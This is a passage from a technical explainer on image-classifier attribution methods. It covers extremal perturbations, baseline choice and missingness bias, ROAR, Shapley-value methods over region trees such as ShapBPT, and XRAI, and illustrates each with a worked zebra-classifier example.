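Anyone can check such a mask by editing the picture. In a picture of a plate of chocolate sauce, the mask covered the spoon, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi looked through the training images and found what appeared to be more spoons than jars. In a picture of a truck, another attribution method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850. Fong and Vedaldi also compared the masks with marked eyes and feet in 3,558 animal photographs, and the eyes mattered more than the feet on average in all 76 animal classes.

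The formula's weak point is λ, because different values give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) objected that the formula adds up a score, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit.

Suppose the preservation game subtracts a penalty λ from the zebra classifier's score for each visible region. A further problem is that no value of λ makes the head and body the single best answer, although they are the smallest sufficient group. The best scores before the penalty, with zero, one, two, three and four visible regions, are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. If λ is below 0.3, the best choice is head, body and grass. If it is above 0.3, the best choice is to show nothing. At exactly 0.3, the best masks of every size from zero to three tie.

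### Fixing the area first

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi removed the price and fixed the area. For a chosen fraction a of the image, they look for

m_a = the smooth mask of area a that gives the highest f(x edited with m).

A perturbation is extremal if no other perturbation of the same area has a larger effect on the output. A deletion version selects the region whose removal lowers the score most, and a hybrid maximises the difference between the score inside the mask and the score outside it. With only four regions, the problem can be solved by hand.

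| Number of regions | Best to keep | Score | Best to remove | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.3 | A or B | 0.2 |
| 2 | A, B | 0.6 | A, C or B, C | −0.1 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.9 | A, B, C | −0.1 |

The best single region to keep is the grass, but the best pair is the head and body, without the grass. A heatmap can't represent this, because the top two regions in any ranking include the top one. Extremal perturbations can, because the method runs a separate search for each area. Adding up the masks of different sizes, as Fong and colleagues did for a benchmark that required a heatmap, loses this information. For the three "keep" masks above, the sum is 2 each for the head, body and grass, and 0 for the fence.

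To pick one region, they take the smallest area whose best mask reaches a threshold f₀:

a* = the smallest a for which f(x edited with m_a) ≥ f₀.

In their experiments, f₀ was the logit of the unedited image, and they tried areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. For the zebra, this threshold is 0.8, and the smallest region that reaches it is the head, body and grass. If f₀ is 0.55, the level at which the prediction becomes "zebra", the smallest region is the head and body. If f₀ is 0.3, it is the grass alone. Anyone who reports the smallest sufficient region should therefore also report the threshold.

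Fong and colleagues point out that one such mask gives information about many others, because every smaller mask must fall short of the threshold. This is true of the mathematical definition, but in practice the search proceeds by small steps and may miss the best mask, and nobody has tested the areas between 5 and 10 per cent. Their regions are better described as the smallest the search found, while ReX starts from a formal definition of a minimal sufficient set.

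The first of two technical devices that make the search work keeps the mask's area fixed. Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in the proportion that gives the chosen area. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, weighted so heavily that the mask has to match the list almost exactly. If the mask should keep half of a four-region picture, the list is 0, 0, 1, 1. A mask that keeps any two regions and removes the other two has a penalty of 0. A mask that makes all four regions half visible has the correct total area but a penalty of 1, so the penalty also pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

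The other device keeps the mask smooth. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, which flattens peaks. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, a single 1 among zeros becomes ½. Fong and colleagues instead multiply each value and its neighbours by weights that fall off with distance, and take the largest product. With weights of ½, 1 and ½, the single 1 stays at 1 and its neighbours rise to ½. The mask still changes gradually, but it can include fully visible pixels. During the search they use a softened maximum, because the slope of a strict maximum would affect only one pixel at a time.

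The resulting masks often start with a distinctive part, such as an elephant's tusk or a banjo's fretboard, and cover more of the object as the area grows. For one porcupine photograph, the best 15 per cent of the image scored higher than the whole. Fong and colleagues also compared the areas below a* and found that in 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, with the six areas listed above, an image whose a* is 5 or 10 per cent passes automatically, as there are no two smaller areas to compare.

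Another test of extremal perturbations was the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest point of a map lies on the object. On the PASCAL VOC photographs with the VGG16 network, extremal perturbations scored 88.0%, RISE 86.9% and Grad-CAM, a gradient method, 86.6%. With ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 90.4% and extremal perturbations 88.9%. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6%. The differences between the methods are small, and the game measures agreement with people, so the main argument for extremal perturbations is that they are clearly defined.

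### Black, blur and generated content

All these methods rely on the classifier's scores for pictures unlike any in its training data. Optimisation makes this problem worse. RISE averages over thousands of masks, so a few anomalous scores have little effect, but a search for the highest or lowest score will select an anomalous score if it finds one. Smooth masks prevent the swirls on the cup, but a half-blurred photograph is still unlike the training pictures.

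The choice of baseline also affects how much information the mask removes. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. One way used DeepFill, an inpainting model that generates content to match the surroundings. They measured how often Inception-v3, an image classifier, still classified the bird correctly.

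| What fills the bird's outline | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring leaves more of an image's information in place than other methods of removal do. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire images, the average probability of the original class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess. Extremal perturbations also use blur, so the visible region only has to supply what the blurred remainder lacks. In a related finding from 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues observed that blurring a small patch barely affects a good classifier, since it can fill in the detail from the surroundings. They therefore used a constant colour for their deletion test and blur for their insertion test.

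The table does not show which baseline is best. Noise gives the lowest accuracy, but a bird-shaped patch of noise may confuse the classifier as well as hide the bird. The 8.9% accuracy with generated content may partly reflect backgrounds typical of particular species. If the bird were removed perfectly, the classifier would still have whatever accuracy it can get from the background alone, and nobody knows what that is.

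Other measurements do favour generated content. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53 × 53 square over 1,000 images and measured only the positions outside the box around the object. A grey square at these positions changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, and a square of generated content changed it by 0.04. Grey squares therefore make the background look more important than it is. Replacing grey with generated content also improved LIME's deletion score from 0.136 to 0.117 and made its maps more consistent between random seeds. The deletion test used a constant fill, so the generated version did not gain an advantage by sharing the test's baseline.

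In the version of the optimised mask that uses an inpainting model, most of the improvement in locating objects came from simplifying the optimisation. The original 2017 method had an error of 29.4%. Simplifying the optimisation, still with blur, reduced this to 24.4%, and adding the inpainting model reduced it only to 24.0%.

Generated content has its own drawbacks. If the square covers part of a freight car, the inpainting model may draw the missing part back in. The score then stays high, and the hidden part looks unimportant even if the classifier relied on it. When DeepFill had to invent the background around a bird, it pasted feathers and beaks into the scenery. It had learned to fill holes from their surroundings, which suits the deletion game. The preservation game, which Fong and colleagues used by default, requires filling in the surroundings from the object. A newer generator might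 draw better backgrounds, but the explanation would still depend on its guess about what belongs there.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave the name "missingness bias" to errors caused by the paint covering part of an image rather than by the loss of the content beneath it. They blacked out random 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which could reasonably describe a grid of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's predictions had little to do with the original picture. It made little difference whether they removed the most or the least important patches first.

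This bias can make an explanation almost worthless. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight baseline colours, and the top-ranked patches for two colours overlapped barely more than random choices would. When they removed the patches that LIME ranked highest, the prediction changed about as often as when they used a ranking from a different network or a random one. LIME's explanations of the ResNet may have been partly correct, but this test could not detect it.

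Jain and colleagues avoided filling removed regions with a colour by using a small vision transformer, ViT-S. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set, with each patch carrying a code for its position, so one can delete some patches and run the network on the rest. The predictions of ViT-S changed far less often, and when they did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. LIME's own ranking now beat rankings from other networks and random rankings. The explanations also no longer varied with the baseline colour, but only because the method no longer used one.

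Deleting patches works only for transformers whose code one can modify, and the regions have to follow the patch grid. A convolutional network, such as ResNet, needs a complete rectangle of pixels. Jain and colleagues had some success retraining such networks on images with half the patches blacked out, so that black squares were no longer unusual inputs.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, proposed a much cheaper correction, MCal, which leaves the network as it is and adjusts only its outputs. If z is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

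Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of offsets. It chooses both so that the adjusted predictions for masked inputs match the original predictions for the unmasked ones as closely as possible. The problem has no false optima, so the fitting is reliable, and it works best with a separate correction for each fraction of hidden features.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class with and without masking, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies match. If a classifier calls half of all clean scans "tumour" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the divergence is about 0.37. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than changing the baseline, retraining, or making a vision transformer ignore the missing patches, though retraining did better on brain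 scans. For XGBoost, a widely used model for tables, the built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the three datasets. A model that accepts missing inputs can therefore still be biased, which tempers the hopes raised in 2022.

MCal's fitting pushes the prediction back towards "tumour" even when a mask covers the whole tumour and "healthy" is a sensible answer. Some of what MCal corrects may therefore be the proper effect of removing evidence. The bias towards "healthy" is still real, since Sridhar and colleagues found that the drift persisted when they left the central patches, where tumours are most likely, unmasked.

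A linear correction can also change an explanation only in limited ways. LIME's coefficients depend linearly on the scores, so if LIME explains logits, a single MCal correction can only mix the original network's maps for its various classes. It cannot recover evidence that the paint has erased from all of them. On the brain scans, correction improved LIME's and SHAP's rankings on a test of whether the top features preserve the model's confidence. But those rankings explain the corrected model, so a user who deploys the original has to assume that they also apply to it.

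### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed the same objection with a test of explanations called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They compute an attribution method's map for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Then they train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. Since the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, the replaced pixels should no longer be outside its training distribution. If the method has found the important pixels, accuracy should fall steeply.

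Their results with random pixels show why retraining is needed. A ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on normal ImageNet photographs. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images still held enough information to classify most of them, so most of the drop came from the original network's unfamiliarity with such images.

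Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

They then tested 18 attribution methods on three image collections, with five training runs for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) did no better than random rankings, and often worse. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Two methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

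The obvious objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the original, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we remove the head from every zebra photograph and retrain. The new network may learn to recognise zebras by the body alone, so accuracy will hardly fall, even though the original classifier loses 0.6 without the head. ROAR would count the head as unimportant because the dataset contains a substitute for it, although the original classifier cannot use that substitute. Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. They accept that when accuracy stays level, the removed pixels may be either useless or redundant, and they test several removal levels to catch the point where the last substitute disappears. But in the zebra case the level accuracy would mislead, because it reflects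 what a network could learn from the images rather than what the original classifier had learned.

ROAR also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method in a ROAR comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. Smoothing that method's maps largely removed the difference. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found the same pattern on three datasets in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed attribution maps without using the model or the data, which could not add information about the model, yet the ROAR scores often improved. They traced this to a bias towards blurry masks, which they also found in ROAD, a variant of the test.

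A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble one another. A new network can predict a scattered missing pixel from those around it, but not one in the middle of a large hole. Extremal perturbations are smooth by design, so they have an advantage in ROAR whether or not they cover the regions the original classifier used.

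## ShapBPT and Shapley values over a tree of regions

ShapBPT divides the classifier's score among regions of the image, whereas an extremal perturbation only marks a region. ShapBPT combines the Shapley value with a tree in which each image region splits into two smaller ones, down to single pixels. Unlike LIME, it can refine its regions while it queries the classifier.

### The Shapley value and its cost

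The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides what a team earns among its players. In an explanation, the players are the features, and v(S) is what the set S earns, meaning the score with only the features in S visible. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the proportion of all orders of uncovering in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the zebra's head, the formula gives the same 0.3 as averaging over the orders did earlier.

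No other formula satisfies four axioms at once:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the score of the full input minus the score of the baseline, 0.8 for the zebra.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount, such as the head and the body, get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the score gets 0.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs.

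Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on the Shapley value and brought several existing attribution methods into one framework. The axioms determine how to divide a score once the features and baseline are chosen, but not how to choose them. The next section covers proven limits on what SHAP and integrated gradients can reveal.

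The formula requires the score for all 2ⁿ masks. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) considers an image of 10 by 10 pixels and a classifier that takes one nanosecond per run. The exact calculation would take tens of trillions of years.

### Sharing between groups first

Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of the Shapley value reduces the work by assuming that the players have already formed groups. It averages only over the orders in which each group's members appear consecutively. This shares the score between the groups first and then within each group.

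This can change the Shapley values. Suppose a stricter classifier gives 0.6 when the head (A), body (B) and grass (C) are all visible, and 0 otherwise. The region that appears last gets the whole 0.6. Each region is last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2. If A and B form a group, only four orders keep them together: ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. The grass is last in two of these and gets 0.3, while the head and the body are each last in one and get 0.15.

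The classifier, photograph and baseline are the same in both calculations. Grouping the head with the grass instead would give the body 0.3. The original zebra classifier does not have this problem because its only joint effect involves two regions, which split it equally under any grouping.

Groups can contain smaller groups, which makes a tree. The Partition Explainer in the SHAP software applies this idea to images. It cuts the picture in half across its longer side, then cuts each half in the same way, down to single pixels if the limit on model evaluations allows. These axis-aligned cuts don't depend on what is in the picture, so it may take many of them to separate an animal from its background.

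### How ShapBPT builds and splits its tree

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Partition Explainer's way of calculating shares but replaces its rectangles with regions that follow the image's colours. It uses a binary partition tree (BPT), which engineers originally developed to describe images at several scales.

The tree grows from the bottom. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance,

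distance = (squared colour range) × area × √perimeter.

All three quantities describe the region that the merger would create. The squared colour range is the sum, over the colour channels, of the squared difference between the highest and lowest values. Mergers that would create an evenly coloured region with a compact outline therefore tend to happen earlier. The area term delays large mergers, which keeps the tree roughly balanced. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,175 mergers before one region covers everything, and these are chosen without using the classifier.

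In a test on 100 images, dropping the perimeter from the formula reduced the best IoU with the object's outline by 3.8%, and dropping the colour range reduced it by 24.4%. Rashid and colleagues kept the area because the tree would become unbalanced without it.

ShapBPT then works down from the top. Let Q be the part of the picture that is already visible and T the region to explain. If T splits into T₁, which contains pixel i, and T₂, the share of pixel i is

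Ω(Q, T) = ½ Ω(Q and T₂, T₁) + ½ Ω(Q, T₁).

The pixel's share is the average of its share with the neighbouring region visible and its share with that region hidden. When the splitting stops, each pixel of T gets an equal part of v(Q and T) − v(Q).

Suppose the zebra picture first splits into two pairs, head and body, and grass and fence. Two runs of the classifier give 0.6 for the head and body alone and 0.2 for the grass and fence alone. The full picture scores 0.8, so the head and body add 0.6 whether or not the grass and fence are visible, and their joint share is 0.6. To divide this share, ShapBPT splits the head from the body once with the grass and fence hidden and once with them visible, using two runs each time. In both cases, the head adds 0.6 if the body is already visible and nothing if it is not, so the head's share is the average, 0.3.

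ShapBPT needs 12 of the 16 masks to split all the regions. The four it skips show one region from each pair, such as the head with the grass. This saves few runs with four regions, and a deeper tree still needs many. At depth d, ShapBPT has to test each of 2^d regions against 2^d different backgrounds, which takes on the order of 4^d runs. Splitting everything takes 10 runs at depth two, 42 at depth three and 682 at depth five, where there are only 32 regions.

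ShapBPT is therefore limited to 100, 500 or 1,000 runs, and it next splits the region with the highest total share. It can use most of these runs on the object, but it may leave a region unsplit because its parts cancel out. For example, a region made up of grass worth 0.3 and fence worth −0.1 has a total of only 0.2. The appendix's pseudocode instead splits the region with the largest weight in the formula first. Since the weight halves at each level, that version would work through the tree level by level, regardless of the scores.

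### Benchmarks and the preference study

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with the Partition Explainer, LIME and several gradient methods in seven experiments, each on between 274 and 621 images. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included ResNet50, two vision transformers and an object detector. They measured insertion and deletion scores and two forms of IoU with a human-drawn outline. ShapBPT had the best overall results, and with 100 runs it already did better than most of its competitors. On ResNet50, the Partition Explainer had a slightly better insertion score, and Grad-CAM reached a similar IoU.

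The evidence is weaker than the overall ranking suggests. LIME had only five masks per segment, and Pihlgren and Främling's results indicate that LIME's formula performs worse with few masks. The significance tests rejected only the hypothesis that all the methods have the same average score, so they do not show that ShapBPT beats any particular method.

One experiment replaced the neural network with an ideal model whose score is the fraction of the object's outline that is visible. Rashid and colleagues call this experiment fully unbiased because the outline is certain to be the right answer. But in this model every pixel contributes independently, so grouping cannot distort the shares, and the background contributes nothing. The experiment is therefore a good test of how quickly a tree isolates an object, but not of whether the shares are right for a classifier that needs several regions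 together or relies on the background.

Twenty graduate students with some background in machine learning took part in the preference study. For each of four images, each student ranked four unlabelled maps from most to least helpful for understanding the prediction.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank | p-value against ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 | 0.079 |
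| LIME | 10% | 2.56 | 0.092 |
| Partition Explainer | 6% | 3.24 | 0.00008 |

Only the advantage over the Partition Explainer is significant at the 0.05 level. The participants said they liked ShapBPT's crisp, clean maps. The crispness comes partly from the tree, which gives every map edges that follow outlines in the picture. The later section on human judgments covers what such preferences can establish.

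### Quadrants and merging by score

h-Shap, the method that Teneggi and colleagues proposed, cuts the image into four quadrants and calculates their exact Shapley values with 16 runs. It discards quadrants whose value is at or below a threshold and cuts the others into four again, until the pieces reach a minimum size. If k of the final pieces matter, the search takes at most 16 × k × log₄(n) runs. For one relevant pixel among a million or so, that is about 160.

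h-Shap can be this fast because it hides everything outside the quadrant it is dividing. This gives the exact Shapley values if one relevant piece is always enough for a positive prediction, as when a single infected cell makes a blood sample positive. Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on coloured shapes, malaria images and traffic lights. It located the targets more accurately than the other Shapley-based methods in all three and was ten to a hundred times faster.

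The zebra classifier breaks the assumption. At first h-Shap gives the head, body and grass 0.3 each and drops the fence. But when it divides the head, the body is hidden, so every piece of the head scores 0 and is discarded. The same happens to the body, leaving only the grass. Teneggi and colleagues saw a related failure when they let the pieces shrink to 5 by 5 pixels, too small for the network to recognise part of a cell. ShapBPT avoids this by testing each region both with its neighbours hidden and with them visible, but the extra backgrounds make it slower.

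*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses the classifier's scores to help build the tree. O-Shap starts from segments enclosed by detected edges, runs the classifier on each segment alone, and merges neighbours with similar scores. This is meant to produce a consistent tree, in which a classifier that recognises a dog in a small region also recognises one in every larger region that contains it.

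The proof that O-Shap achieves this assumes that a merged region scores about the average of its parts, which need not be true of real classifiers. The zebra's head and body each score 0 alone but 0.6 together, and in Kelly and Chockler's example, adding a few pixels changed the classifier's label from "ladybug" to "newt". Two regions with similar scores in isolation do not necessarily work together. O-Shap would correctly merge the head with the body, since both score 0, but would just as readily merge the head with a neighbouring patch of sky that also scores 0.

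Zhou and colleagues also argue that the dummy axiom is unsuitable for images, because every pixel in a patch might add nothing while the patch as a whole matters. But the axiom defines a dummy as a pixel that adds nothing to the score, whichever other pixels are already uncovered. If every pixel in the patch were a dummy, uncovering them one by one would never change the score, so the patch as a whole could not matter. Pixels that duplicate their neighbours are not dummies, and the Shapley value gives them a share of the score.

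The results for ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs are mixed:

| | O-Shap | SHAP | h-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IoU with the object | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
| Agreement with bounding boxes | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |
| Seconds per image | 2.52 | 3.65 | 0.48 |

Of the three methods compared, O-Shap follows outlines best but does worst on bounding boxes. Both tests measure agreement with people, and neither includes ShapBPT, so they don't show whether merging regions by score or by colour gives more faithful shares.

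### When a group's share equals the sum of its members'

In the stricter classifier, the head and body each have a Shapley value of 0.2, which adds up to 0.4, but as a group they get 0.3. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, call such a mismatch a conflict of attributions and trace it to interactions, the joint effects of several features. An AND interaction takes effect when all its features are visible, and an OR interaction when at least one is. They prove that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its features.

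They then define a new attribution for a group, which counts only interactions that contain the whole group and gives the group a portion according to its size. The members' Shapley values add up to this attribution plus a conflict term, which comes from interactions that involve some members of the group but not others. Without such interactions, the sum equals the group's attribution.

This theorem does not explain the gap between 0.4 and 0.3. The stricter classifier's only interaction contains both head and body, so the new definition gives the group two thirds of 0.6, or 0.4, and there is no conflict. The 0.3 comes from recalculating the Shapley value with the group as a single player, which divides the interaction equally between the two groups it touches instead of among the three regions. The two totals always match if every interaction either stays inside one group or includes the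 same number of features from each group it touches.

The 0.4 depends on how someone divided the picture, just as the 0.3 does, so there is no reason to treat 0.4 as the true value and 0.3 as a distortion. If the grass is split into left and right regions and the classifier needs both, each of the four regions gets a Shapley value of 0.15. The grass as a whole then gets 0.3, and the head and body together also get 0.3, as they did when they were grouped. The axioms guarantee a fair division among the chosen units, so the result can change when the units do.

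Zheng and colleagues' more useful contribution is a test of whether the model treats a group as a unit. Their measure Q, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the strength of the interactions that contain the whole group with the strength of all interactions that involve any of its members, weighting each interaction by the group's share of it. In the original zebra classifier, Q is 1 for head and body and 0 for head and grass. On neural networks trained to copy simple functions with known interactions, Q averaged 0.948 for groups that always acted together and 0.013 for groups that never did.

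Zheng and colleagues also tried it on BERT-large, an older language model that they had trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in two, had a Q of 0.425. These are single examples, but the difference is in the expected direction. Finding the interactions requires every mask, so they selected ten words per sentence, which gives 1,024 masks.

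### Grouped columns in tables

In a table, columns can be grouped by meaning. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) calculate Shapley values with each group of columns as one player. For a model that predicts house prices, one group might hold the size, age and number of rooms, and another the distances to shops and public transport. Grouping 50 columns into five groups reduces the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10 trillion.

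Jullum and colleagues also suggest grouping statistically dependent columns. If ten columns carry nearly the same information, each may get a small share of the credit, and a reader could miss that together they determine the prediction.

They prove that a group's value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Their proof needs independence because they use the average prediction given the known columns instead of replacing hidden columns with a fixed baseline, so a house's location can also supply information about its hidden price history. Where the conditions fail, they prefer to calculate values for the groups directly, which satisfies the Shapley axioms for the groups and takes less time. They add that no grouping is standard and that explaining the same prediction with several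 groupings can be informative.

In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) object to the artificial inputs that SHAP creates by mixing values from different examples. Their alternative, DFAX, uses only real examples and the classifier's predictions for them. It gives a feature a high attribution if its value is common among examples of the predicted class and rare among the others.

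They compared DFAX with groupShapley, which they call GroupSHAP, by marking the 100 highest-ranked pixels in pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They found that GroupSHAP's pixels traced faint outlines but otherwise looked almost random, whereas DFAX picked out distinctive areas such as the hollow centre of a "0". They compared only a few images by eye, without scores, so this is weak evidence about grouping.

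Li and Ting published scores for ordinary SHAP on ten datasets of tables, text and images. On insertion, where higher is better, SHAP averaged 0.546, worse than a random ranking (0.584) and DFAX (0.771). On deletion, where lower is better, SHAP scored 0.525, better than the random ranking (0.571) but worse than DFAX (0.324). The test favoured DFAX to some extent, because Li and Ting had tuned its settings to improve these same two scores on other examples. The test also filled hidden features with random noise, whereas SHAP's calculation had used values from real examples.

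Another problem with using DFAX to explain a classifier is that it examines one feature at a time and never checks what happens when that feature changes. If every polar bear picture contains snow, DFAX will mark the snow even if the classifier uses only the bear.

### Whether colour can be the right guide

ShapBPT assumes that neighbouring areas of similar colour probably have similar Shapley values. This is plausible for a patch of sky or a ladybird's red back, but less so for a zebra, because merging a black stripe with a white one produces about the largest colour range possible. Parts of the animal may therefore join their surroundings before they join each other.

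If a region mixes zebra and grass, ShapBPT can correct the boundary by splitting the region further, provided that it has enough runs left. This is an advantage over LIME, which cannot split its regions. But the tree still affects how the credit is shared, however far the splitting goes. Suppose the score requires four regions together. A balanced tree gives each a quarter of the credit. A tree that separates them one at a time gives them a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, even after it has split every region down to its pixels. The area term limits this effect by keeping the tree balanced, but it does not ensure that the important regions sit at equal depths.

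A colour tree can thus be right for a model whose regions contribute independently or in pairs, but for other models only if the tree happens to match how they combine regions. Jullum and colleagues' advice to try several groupings offers a simple check, since a share that changes greatly between a colour tree and a rectangular one depends heavily on the tree. Q gives a more direct check for the largest regions, and with ten regions it needs 1,024 runs, about the same as ShapBPT's largest budget.

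## XRAI, gradient saliency and tests on randomised models

Most of the methods described so far hide parts of the picture and record how the score changes. XRAI instead computes gradients, the slopes of the score with respect to each pixel, and ranks regions by adding up values derived from those gradients over segments of the picture. This avoids scoring thousands of masks, but it makes XRAI only as reliable as the gradients, and researchers have found several ways in which gradient maps can mislead.

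### Slopes at one point and along a path

The simplest form of gradient saliency uses the slopes at the picture itself as attributions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues credit the idea to papers that Erhan, Baehrens, Simonyan and their colleagues published between 2009 and 2013.

To calculate slopes for the zebra classifier, we need scores for regions that are only partly visible. Let a, b, c and d run from 0 (painted over) to 1 (fully visible), and suppose that

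zebra score = 0.6ab + 0.3c − 0.1d.

When every input is zero or one, this gives the same sixteen scores as before. For values in between, the score now changes gradually, whereas earlier a slightly darkened head still counted as fully visible. The slope for the head is 0.6b, so it depends on how much of the body is visible.

| | Head | Body | Grass | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full image | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
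| Gradient at the blank image | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Integrated gradients instead averages the slopes between the baseline x̄ and the picture x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα,

where i is the pixel and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. For the zebra's head the slope at α is 0.6α, which averages 0.3. The four attributions equal the Shapley shares and, like them, add up to 0.8.

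This match depends on how the classifier scores half-visible regions, because integrated gradients uses the network's responses to dimmed versions of the picture. If the first term were 0.6a²b instead of 0.6ab, all sixteen masks would keep their scores, so the Shapley shares would stay the same. Integrated gradients, however, would give the head 0.4 and the body 0.2.

Grad-CAM, a form of class activation map, uses slopes from further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer. This layer produces a set of coarse maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to the map's values, adds the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. The result is smooth because the layer has far fewer positions than the picture has pixels.

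### How XRAI builds its regions

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) segments the image six times to avoid depending on one particular segmentation. It uses Felzenszwalb's graph-based algorithm, with scale settings from 50 to 1,200 to get segments of different sizes. It discards segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels, because the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge usually belong together. The segments overlap heavily, since each of the six segmentations covers the whole image.

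XRAI then calculates integrated gradients from two baselines, one black and one white. With a black baseline alone, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0, because the formula multiplies the slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. In a photograph of a black beetle, the black baseline gave attributions to the bright background instead of the beetle's dark centre. Every pixel's distances from the two baselines add up to the same total.

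The regions come from a simple loop. Starting with an empty mask, XRAI computes for every remaining segment

gain = sum of the attributions of its pixels outside the mask / number of those pixels,

adds the segment with the highest gain to the mask, and repeats until the mask covers the picture or the segments run out. The order of the additions is the ranking. In a photograph with two goldfinches, the top 3% of the area was one bird and the top 10% was both. (The published scores come from a variant that computes the gain over the mask and the new segment together. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the version above can do better.)

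For the original zebra formula, the head, the body and the grass tie, and the fence comes last. With a²b, the order is head, grass, body, fence. The top two regions are then the head and the grass, which score only 0.3 together. XRAI cannot detect this because it never runs the classifier again once it has the attributions. An extremal perturbation covering half of the picture would select the head and the body, because it scores the two together.

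Kapishnikov and colleagues justify summing attributions over a region with a test function of two pixels. The score peaks when both pixels are 127, and changing either one flips the prediction, yet integrated gradients sometimes gives one of them an attribution of 0. They observe that the sum over both pixels is reliable. But these two pixels are the entire input, and the attributions of an entire input always add up to the score difference. The sum over one region of a photograph has no such guarantee.

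Their cat-and-dog photograph gives better support. In the map for "cat", the attributions added up to a positive number inside the cat's box and a negative number inside the dog's, as they should if the dog counts against "cat". The plain gradients traced the edges of both animals whichever class was being explained.

"XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions" compares XRAI with other methods by blurring each photograph completely, restoring the pixels in order of attribution, and plotting the classifier's accuracy against the information in the picture, estimated from its compressed file size. A second version replaces accuracy with the probability of the original class, divided by its value for the sharp photograph. The table gives the areas under both curves for the two networks used in the 2019 paper; larger areas are better.

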